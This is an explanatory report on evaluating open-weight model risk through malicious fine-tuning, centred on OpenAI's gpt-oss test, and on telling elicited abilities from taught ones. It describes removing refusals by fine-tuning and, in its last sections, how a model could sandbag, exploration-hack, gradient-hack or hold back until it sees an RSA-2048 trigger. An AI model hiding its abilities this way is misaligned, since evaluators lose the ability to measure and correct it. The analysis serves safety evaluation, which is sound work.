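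According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering training data seems to work when developers remove a whole scientific field, but not when they try to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is also unclear how a developer could filter out offensive hacking without weakening the model's ability to defend computer systems, because both draw on much of the same knowledge.

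### Defending a fine-tuning API

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a company that trains a customer's model on its own machines can screen the customer's data, change how the training runs, and repair or test the finished model before the customer can use it.

Screening the data is not enough, as the successful attacks by Murphy and colleagues showed. They point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, so the company has to block them all. Screening also misses damage that the customer didn't intend. In the TamperBench results, fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

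For both reasons, a company also needs to test the fine-tuned model. Such tests are imperfect too. The AI auditor described earlier missed many attacks, even though it could compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Companies can reduce the remaining risk by checking who their customers are and monitoring how they use the tuned models.

None of this prevents someone from using a closed model's answers to train an open one elsewhere. The closed model's safeguards provide some protection by limiting what it will write. In the chemistry study, training Llama 3.3 70B on openly harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a PGR of 50.9%, while training it on harmless ones gave 33.7%. Safeguards that block the harmful answers would therefore remove about a third of the gain. But harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus gave a PGR of 71.1%, measured against the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet,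 so the improvement in the closed model outweighed the protection from its safeguards.

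## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it, a process they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Developers of earlier open models had estimated the possible harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that such figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

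OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in dangerous biology.

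### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The imagined attacker is technically skilled, has good infrastructure for RL and millions of dollars to spend on computing, and can collect training data on harmful subjects. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, more because of a lack of expertise than because of the price of chips. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $4 per chip-hour, that would cost $8.4 million, also a seven-figure sum, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

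The team used the same RL software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match. This largely meets Clymer's condition that the red team be at least as capable as the adversary, but only for the adversary the team assumed. METR (2025), an evaluation group that reviewed the method, notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to use.

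To remove refusals, the team ran a further round of RL that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks. To add skill, the team trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. They did not try to improve the model's ability to speed up AI research, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they judged that gpt-oss was far from the High capability level in this area and that a little more training was unlikely to change this.

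### Results in biology

For biology, the team trained the model to search the web as it reasoned and to answer expert-level questions. In early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team added training on that skill.

OpenAI then compared the tuned gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a result below o3's counted as reassuring. The table shows how the tuned gpt-oss did on four tests.

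| Test | Expert baseline | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is rarely written down) | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two | 1 point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
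| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab protocols) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss. When OpenAI repeated the tests on the release version, o3 led on tacit knowledge as well.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped the team run four further tests. On average, the tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. These tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio finished its analysis.

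The team also gave the model more computing power during the test by having several copies answer each multiple-choice question independently and taking the most common answer. This did not raise the scores.

Another experiment compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training but not in o4-mini's, so the team expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology. After the same training to remove refusals, the two did about equally well. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering biology out of the training data gives lasting protection, but they tried to remove a subject entirely, whereas OpenAI only reduced the amount of biology data. A model that sees half as many documents on a subject can still learn most of it.

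### Results in cybersecurity

The team trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model must carry out an attack from beginning to end.

Training raised the score on professional challenges slightly, within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Without hints, every model scored 0% on the cyber ranges. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, while OpenAI's results for the release version show none.

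The researchers then looked for gains that RL might not have produced. They trained the model to imitate successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model, and they had it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four points.

An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would go by fitting a curve to the share of challenges solved within $k$ attempts:

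$$\text{share solved} = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and $\alpha$ describes how independent the attempts are. If $\alpha = 1$, they are fully independent, while a lower value means that the model tends to repeat its mistakes. For example, if $p$ is 20%, the chance of at least one success passes 75% after seven attempts with $\alpha = 1$, but after 39 with $\alpha = 0.5$. From their actual results, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That might be acceptable to an attacker searching a private copy of some open-source code for flaws, but probably not to one who wanted to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network.

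### Why biology improved and hacking did not

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and using a browser. The effect was largest on the long-form questions, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the tuned model beat the experts.

Neither change could improve the model's hacking much. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing produced helpful information only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, using its tools poorly and abandoning promising approaches too soon, which had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so a little more training on hacking was unlikely to fix these weaknesses.

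In this study, fine-tuning mattered most where refusals hid an ability the model already had. An evaluator with a helpful-only model and a browser would probably have found most of the biology gain. Giving a model a browser doesn't require changing its weights, although the team also trained gpt-oss to browse better.

The results give less support to the premise that attackers can use fine-tuning to add skill. They don't refute it, because a model trained with less RL might have improved more. The cyber training dataset was also small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

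Counting refusals can also miss indirect ones. When Meta tested an unmodified gpt-oss-120b for its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model sometimes described how to solve a hacking challenge without attempting it. Meta's testers thought these responses might be "soft refusals". If so, safety training may have hidden some cyber ability too, but OpenAI's version without refusals still did no better than o3.

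### How far the comparison with o3 can be trusted

The conclusion that gpt-oss could not reach High depends on the claims that an attacker could not raise its capabilities above o3's and that o3 was below High.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the first. Their training sets were small. Their scaffolds were simple, with little more than a browser or a terminal, although other researchers had got better results from systems that track progress and divide work among several agents. They also did not try further pre-training on the biology documents that had been filtered out. An attacker who improved on any of these might get more out of the model than they did.

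Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and only the long-form biology questions drew many refusals. Such tests are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it, because a model that cannot find the mistake in an ordinary lab protocol probably lacks a skill that a weapons project would require, while one that can may still fail at the rest of the project. OpenAI also notes that gpt-oss cannot process images, which limits its usefulness in a laboratory.

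The second claim is harder for outsiders to check. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so that test seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. Readers can therefore see that the tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but not how close either model was to counting as High. By then, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

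The three outside reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft with results for o4-mini, not gpt-oss, so they were reviewing the method before the main experiment. They made 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight.

The review improved the study. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overestimated performance. OpenAI also added training on protocol errors and reported more clearly which failures were refusals and which came from a lack of ability. METR considers five of its six most urgent requests met and the sixth, for clear criteria, only partly met.

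However, OpenAI had set narrow terms. Recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

### Marginal and absolute risk

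A model's absolute risk is the harm people could do with it, and its marginal risk is the harm its release would add to what they could already do with other tools. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases. The argument for this is that withholding a model prevents little harm if people who would misuse it can download an equally dangerous one elsewhere, and it deprives everyone else of the benefits.

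Marginal risk is difficult to measure fairly. Let $g$ be the highest score that attackers could get from gpt-oss and $r$ the highest they could get from the best rival open model. The quantity of interest is $g - r$. Evaluators have only their own results, $\hat g$ and $\hat r$, which may fall short of those limits. The error in their comparison is

$$(\hat g - \hat r) - (g - r) = (r - \hat r) - (g - \hat g).$$

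Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, so they probably missed more of the rivals' ability and exaggerated the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss. That error favours caution in a decision about release. But the study did not measure how dangerous the rival models could become after fine-tuning, and an attacker could choose any of them.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study. Their scores strengthened the conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art, which made its release easier to justify even though gpt-oss itself was no safer.

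If every developer reasons this way, small steps can add up. Suppose the best open model scores 45 on some test of dangerous ability, a score of 60 would be unacceptable, and developers consider a release harmless if it improves on the best existing model by no more than 3 points. After five releases that each add 3 points, the best open model scores 60, even though every developer has followed the rule.

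Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend justifies a different threshold. They also argue that the threshold should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because developers cannot add safeguards to an open model later.

OpenAI had justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with other companies' open models, and nine months later gpt-oss was part of the baseline for a Meta release. In May 2026, Meta assessed Code World Model, an open-weight programming model, against three existing open models, including gpt-oss-120b. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges and gpt-oss solved 11. Meta concluded that releasing Code World Model was unlikely to add meaningful risk.

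### What has changed since 2025

A score below o3's means much less now. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, OpenAI reported 69.1% for o3 and 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists six open models from July 2026 or earlier with scores between 70.7% and 80.6%. The best closed model on the list, Claude Fable 5, scored 95.0%. The test conditions differ, and programming ability is not a measure of danger, but open models have clearly passed the level of general ability that OpenAI used as its reference point.

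Closed models have also now reached the High rating in cybersecurity, which o3 did not. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported that every model they had evaluated was well short of that rating. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026). A developer can no longer assume that an open model is safe because it is less capable than the best closed ones.

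Some recent models don't have strong refusals to remove. Callahan reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* that British and American government testers found in July 2026 that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from taking part in offensive cyber operations. Its developer, Moonshot AI, then released the weights. An attacker would fine-tune a model like this mainly to add skill, which was the part of OpenAI's test that had the least effect.

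OpenAI extended its 2025 judgement of gpt-oss to gpt-oss-safeguard, a later pair of models that it fine-tuned to classify content, on the grounds that it had trained them without additional biological or cybersecurity data. This argument is plausible, since an attacker could already start from the original gpt-oss, but it is not a new test. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model whenever its post-training changes materially.

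Attackers can also get better training data than OpenAI's team used. The team trained gpt-oss to imitate hacking solutions from a forerunner of o3, and much stronger models are now available. In the chemistry experiments described earlier, outputs from a newer closed model made better training data. Someone who maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss today might therefore make it more capable than OpenAI did. The marginal risk from gpt-oss has probably still fallen, because that person could start from a stronger open model instead.

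### Similar tests by other developers

Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar test on Inkling, which it released in July 2026, though some lists name gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight release tested in this way. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models.

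This was a narrower test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training to remove refusals but no training to improve the model at biology or hacking, and it gives no scores for the modified versions. If Inkling resembles gpt-oss, removing refusals would reveal much of what an attacker could gain. But Inkling has 975 billion weights, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that removing safeguards from two older families of models increased dangerous capabilities more in the larger models. Inkling can also interpret images, and being unable to do so was one of the limitations that made gpt-oss less useful in a laboratory. Thinking Machines says it considered whether the ability to interpret images would make harmful abilities easier to use.

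OpenAI also accepts that matching existing open models is not enough to justify a release. It says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

Meta chose not to fine-tune Code World Model maliciously. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, although it plans to explore malicious fine-tuning tests in future. The assumption is reasonable for most individual users, but it does not account for the modified copies that experts publish. Meta tuned its prompts to get the best performance from the model, so its result is a careful estimate of what people could do by prompting alone.

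On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each candidate for open release with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. The policy also refers to red lines, or unacceptable outcomes, from a Chinese risk framework. These fixed limits could prevent the gradual escalation that comparisons alone would allow, if DeepSeek applies them to what an attacker could turn the model into.

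Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues report that selected security partners tested the model first, then a wider group gained access, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release lets a developer learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model, but cannot replace a worst-case test.

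## Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability a model already has or teach it a new one. Both raise test scores, and with enough training data a model might pass almost any test. A critic can therefore object that a high score after fine-tuning reflects what the evaluators taught the model rather than what it could do before.

In an online discussion of dangerous-capability tests, one participant predicted that fine-tuning a model on a billion tokens of virology papers would greatly raise its score on a virology test. That might happen even if the pre-training data had included the same papers, because the model would have seen them more recently. An attacker with the weights could train the model in the same way, but an evaluator couldn't tell from the higher score whether the model had been hiding an ability.

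### When the origin of a skill matters

In estimating what a human attacker could achieve, a skill taught by fine-tuning counts as much as one revealed by it, provided the attacker has the resources to teach it. Suppose one model reaches 70% on a hacking test after training on 200 public exercises, and another reaches 70% only after 50 specialists spend a year writing examples. Almost anyone with the weights could achieve the first result, but the second would take a state or a large company, so the evaluator's choice of training budget matters a great deal.

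Saturation can still mislead the evaluator if the training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. The model can then memorise the answers and score 100% but be no more useful to an attacker, because it hasn't learned to solve new problems.

The origin of an ability matters when evaluators want to know whether a model hides what it can do. They have reason to distrust a model's other results if it concealed a skill, but not if it learned the skill during the test. Origin also matters for what Redwood Research calls generalization-bounding elicitation, which concerns what the model itself might do once deployed. The deployed model cannot use a skill that evaluators taught only to their own copy.

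Some forum participants have tried to use a number to separate revealing an ability from teaching it. One proposed calling a model capable of a task if fine-tuning on at most 1,000 reasonable examples would get it to do the task. The same person thought a much larger effort, costing perhaps 1% of the pre-training budget, could plausibly give a model new abilities.

### What teaching costs

Whether an ability was latent or absent before fine-tuning affects an attacker indirectly, by changing the resources needed to produce it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability already present in the model from teaching one it lacked. People with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, while teaching a new one takes more information. Accuracy alone does not separate the two cases, because a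 model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before training, and both can improve afterwards.

Teaching an ability sometimes takes little training, however. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material from models' training data. This slowed their largest models' progress in medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. Yet Marosi and Antal (2026) report in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that fine-tuning could make such models match unfiltered ones, using less than 0.2% as many tokens as pre-training.

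Marosi and Antal found that a model needs less data to learn a withheld skill as it improves at everything else. They trained models with 7 billion weights on web text but left out the training signal for countries' capitals, then restored it at different stages. Starting from the last three stages of one training run, the model needed 15%, 11% and then 1.8% of the data it would have needed to learn the capitals from scratch. An attacker who lacks the data to teach a skill to today's open model may therefore be able to teach it to next year's.

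A low score before fine-tuning is also a poor guide to how much data the fine-tuning will need. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of training runs that started from models with almost no measurable skill. The starting scores correctly predicted which run would need less data in 53% of pairs, little better than chance. A measure based on the performance of a comparable model whose training had included the skill was right in 85% of pairs.

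### Too little training to teach much

Evaluators can make teaching less likely by using very few examples. A single example can reveal a lot if the model only needs to know what the task is. Donoway and colleagues note that a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably answer "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows it which kind of answer to give without teaching it arithmetic. *Bits That Count*, a companion study, found that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that one example was sometimes enough.

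Another way to limit how much fine-tuning can teach a model is to train very few of its weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights produced up to half the improvement that full fine-tuning did.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar restriction to look for hidden behaviours. An earlier search had found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour, changing only 5% of the weights in a LoRA correction. This produced 64% of the effect of training the whole correction for false claims about code, but no effect for the other two behaviours.

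Training the whole correction made the difference between the behaviours disappear. This is the saturation that the forum participant was worried about. Researchers have tried the method on behaviours a model could already produce but rarely did, not on abilities it might lack, and nobody has measured how often it gives false alarms or misses something.

Fine-tuning on even one example can teach a model to do better at a task, not just reveal what it could already do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models were hiding abilities. The team fine-tuned the models on one correct demonstration per task. This restored the scores of the models that were hiding abilities, but it also raised an honest reference model's score on a set of reasoning problems by 10 points. Another honest model gained 10 points on a science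 test, and the team wrongly continued to suspect it. On noughts and crosses, one demonstration took most models to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

### New questions in the same format

An evaluator can train on more examples if none of them helps with the test questions. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied this idea to models that had been through unlearning. For one dataset, they trained each model on 628 questions about the years of major twentieth-century events and tested it on 157 others. Learning when one event took place doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated one, so any large improvement on the test questions had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

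They reported the result as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same training}}.$$

It is important to train the original model as well, because practice with the question format could help both models. For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method tested that had done little damage to the model's other knowledge.

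Deeb and Roger also checked that their questions were independent. They invented people with random birth years, then took a model that had never seen these birth years and trained it on some of them. Its best accuracy on the rest was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

This approach is difficult to apply to skills. Dates are separate facts, but practice on one programming problem helps with the next, so an evaluator cannot easily divide programming into unrelated halves. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from a test of hazardous knowledge for this reason. Failing to recover anything is also weaker evidence than succeeding, because a model might hide each fact separately, in which case training it to reveal some would not make it reveal the others.

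### The shape of the learning curve

Evaluators can also plot the score against the number of training examples. A sharp rise after a few examples suggests that the model already had the ability, while a slow climb suggests that fine-tuning taught it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) supports this interpretation. Models in the study learned medical facts fastest when the facts were already latent, meaning that the model contained them but did not reliably give them as its top answer.

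Donoway and colleagues turn the curve into a measurement. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example. The loss measures in bits how badly the model predicts the correct answer. Let $L$ be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length after $n$ examples is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

EDL estimates how much generally useful information the model has absorbed from the training data. If the labels are random, the model has nothing general to learn, so EDL is close to zero however long training lasts.

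As an invented example, suppose model A already has the ability. Its loss is 4 bits on the first example and 1 bit on every later one. Model B lacks the ability, and its loss stays at 4 bits for the first 50 examples before dropping to 1. Dividing the EDL by the number of examples gives:

| Training examples | Model A, bits per example | Model B, bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
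| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.15 |

After 100 examples, both models reach the same loss of 1 bit. But A's figure falls from the start, while B's rises first. Donoway and colleagues associate the first pattern with eliciting and the second with teaching. They also report that after researchers taught a model a related skill, a task that had shown the teaching pattern showed the eliciting one, and the model needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task.

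Learning the answer format can distort the curve, because a model may improve quickly at first just by learning to reply with a single letter. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

A more serious difficulty is that a model can quickly learn an ability it never had. Marosi and Antal trained chess models without the signal that teaches them how to respond to check. Once they restored the signal, the models needed less than 1% of the data needed to train from scratch, not counting a short warm-up. Models that had learned the skill and then lost it were 5 to 20 times faster still. In a similar comparison on English grammar, however, the never-taught models needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as much data as those that had learned the skill and lost it, so learning speed barely distinguished the two groups.

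Slow learning can also mislead. *DETER* (2026) found that suppressing medical knowledge during pre-training made it much slower to acquire later than filtering out the medical text did. Two models can therefore lack the same knowledge and still learn it at very different speeds.

### Comparing with a control model

What counts as fast learning depends on how fast a model without the ability would learn. A control model that is known to lack the ability provides that comparison. Suppose fine-tuning raises the target model's score on a test from 20 to 60, and the same training raises the control's score from 18 to 45. The difference between the gains is

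$$(60-20)-(45-18) = 40-27 = 13.$$

Teaching added 27 points for a model that had no ability to reveal, so it could account for 27 of the target's 40 points. The other 13 points suggest the target already had some ability.

This calculation assumes that the control lacks the ability and that the two models learn new material equally well. If the control already had some of the ability, part of its 27-point gain was revealed rather than taught. If the target is a stronger model, it may have gained the extra 13 points by learning faster. Taylor and colleagues' honest reference model was weaker than the models under suspicion, so its gains were only a rough guide to how much an equally strong honest model would gain.

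Refusals can also create a false difference. If the target refused many questions before training and the control did not, the 13 points may come from the target refusing less after training. The evaluator should remove refusals from both models before measuring the starting scores.

The calculation also assumes that the taught and revealed parts of a gain add up, but training can't teach a model what it already knows. A target that had the whole ability from the start could gain all 40 points by revealing it, even though the control had to learn its 27. The 13-point difference is therefore evidence of prior ability, but it doesn't measure how much of that ability was hidden. More training can even remove this evidence, because if both models eventually reach 95, the target will have gained 75 points and the control 77.

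The ideal control is a model trained in the same way as the target but without the relevant data. O'Brien and colleagues trained such pairs in their work on data filtering, but a developer would rarely pay to train a frontier model twice.

A control task requires fewer resources. Marosi and Antal scrambled which responses to check counted as correct, creating a false rule that was as hard to learn as the true one. Models trained from scratch needed almost exactly the same amount of data for both. Partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the false rule as for the true one, so their earlier training had helped specifically with the true rule. But these models had never received the training signal for responses to check. A control task can therefore show that a model has a head start, but not whether it once had the full ability or had only learned related things.

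### Training that damages the model

Fine-tuning can also make a model look less dangerous than it is by damaging its abilities. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) removed refusals from six open models using the same training recipe. Their performance on general tasks fell by an average of 13.4%, and the share of their conversation summaries containing factual errors rose by an average of 41 percentage points. Removing refusals without training reduced general performance by only 2.2%, so most of the damage came from the training rather than the loss of refusals.

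Three of the six models became worse at helping with cyberattacks after training. One of them, a small reasoning model, refused 81% of harmful requests before training and 35% afterwards, but its success rate on the cyberattack test fell from 80.5% to 60.1%. An evaluator who looked only at the trained version would have underestimated what the original could do. Similarly, when Taylor and colleagues trained models not to refuse, refusals almost disappeared, but scores on most of the capability tests fell.

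Fine-tuning does not always cause such damage. Murphy and colleagues' attacks left the general ability of most of the models they tested nearly unchanged, and a skilled attacker would discard a version that had become less capable. A fall in the score after training is evidence about that particular training run rather than the model's limits, so an evaluator estimating what attackers could do should use the better of the scores from before and after training.

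### Different results from the same training

Training the same model on the same data twice can produce noticeably different results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary instructions and repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a program's random choices. They then measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each of 150 saved versions fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

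Some of the variation came from the test itself, because a model chooses its words partly at random. One fine-tuned model refused a request in one test and fulfilled it in another. Fine-tuned models generally varied more between repeated tests than the originals. These figures measure willingness to comply, so scores for ability may be more or less stable.

To check whether training itself caused the loss of safety, Fraser and colleagues also trained one model on its own answers to the same ordinary questions. This model was much less harmful than the versions trained on answers written by people, so the new content seemed to matter more than the process of training. Evaluators could include a similar run in a capability test to separate these two effects.

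Random variation can easily overwhelm a comparison with a control model. Suppose each of the four scores in the earlier example has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the 13-point difference is

$$\sqrt{3^2+3^2+3^2+3^2} = 6,$$

which gives a 95% range of roughly 1 to 25 points. The target may have had a substantial ability already, or almost none.

Repeating the training narrows this range, but how the evaluator should combine the runs depends on the question. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, the evaluator may train five versions and keep the best, as an attacker can, provided that a fresh set of questions confirms the best score was not luck. To search for hidden ability, the evaluator needs to average several runs for both the target and the control. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of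 five will be about 3.5 points above the average by chance, so comparing the target's best run with a single run of the control would make a model with no hidden ability appear to have some.

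## When a model could resist being trained to show its abilities

A low score after fine-tuning is reassuring only if the training could have brought out the ability being tested. Evaluators can do the training badly, and a capable model might also make it fail.

Deliberate resistance to training matters more when the concern is a misaligned model than when it is human misuse. A model that resists an evaluator's training will probably resist an attacker's too, so an evaluator as skilled as the attacker still gets a roughly correct estimate of what the attacker could make the model do, unless the model would cooperate with the attacker. But a misaligned model could hide an ability from the evaluator and later use it without anyone's help.

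### What each kind of test assumes

Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* sorts tests by whether and how evaluators train the model, and gives a condition for trusting each.

A test without training works only if the model does not game it. Such a test does not correct wrong answers, so a model that recognised it could score as low as it liked. Evaluators might disguise the test as real use, but a cautious model could assume that it is always being tested until it sees proof otherwise. Hubinger borrows an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which the proof is the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody is known to have factored. A model could check the factors with one multiplication, but evaluators cannot produce them for a test. If a model revealed a dangerous ability only after seeing the factors, evaluators could not write a prompt that would expose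 it.

RL should correct this behaviour, because whenever the model does well, training makes it more likely to do well again. But RL can reinforce only what the model tries. This correction fails if the model avoids successful attempts so that training has nothing to reinforce, which is called exploration hacking.

Evaluators can counter exploration hacking by first using SFT on human examples, so that the model sometimes succeeds. People choose RL for tasks they cannot demonstrate well, but Hubinger argues that even weak examples may be enough to get the model started, after which RL can improve on them. To hold back, a model then has to predict which tasks people can demonstrate.

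Suppose evaluators train a model to look for deception in its own internal workings, but their only examples come from other models. A deceptive model could correctly guess that nobody knows how to find its particular kind of deception, because otherwise they would have caught it already. If the model reports finding nothing, evaluators learn very little.

SFT on matched examples avoids the problem. Evaluators split a set of questions at random, train the model on the answers to one part and test it on the other. The model makes no attempts of its own during training, so it has nothing to withhold. The method still requires that the model does not engage in gradient hacking. Hubinger's earlier *Gradient hacking* describes how a model with its own goal might act in ways that influence how training changes it. For example, the model might arrange to perform badly if its goal changed. Because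 training moves the weights towards better performance, it would then tend to keep the goal unchanged.

Hubinger expects gradient hacking to be very difficult, because the model would have to predict how changes to its own weights would affect its thinking. SFT tests should therefore remain trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability. The exceptions are models that can edit their own weights or record commitments in a database.

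### Why RL depends on the model's attempts

A common form of RL has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. The advantage of attempt $i$, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its scores.

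Suppose the model makes eight attempts, each scored 1 for success or 0 for failure. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero (the software avoids dividing by the standard deviation of zero) and the scores don't contribute to any change in the weights. If one attempt succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The success then has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.38. A single success therefore provides a strong training signal, but the model has to produce one first.

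| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups of eight with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% |

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, evaluators would need about 80,000 attempts to get 80 groups the model could learn from. Larger groups would contain successes more often, but each success would still take 1,000 attempts on average.

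The same limit applies to models that are trying their best. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RL might take a model from solving 10% of maths problems to 80%, but a model that solves none will make no progress. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from a flat score during RL whether the model is unable to do the task or is avoiding success.

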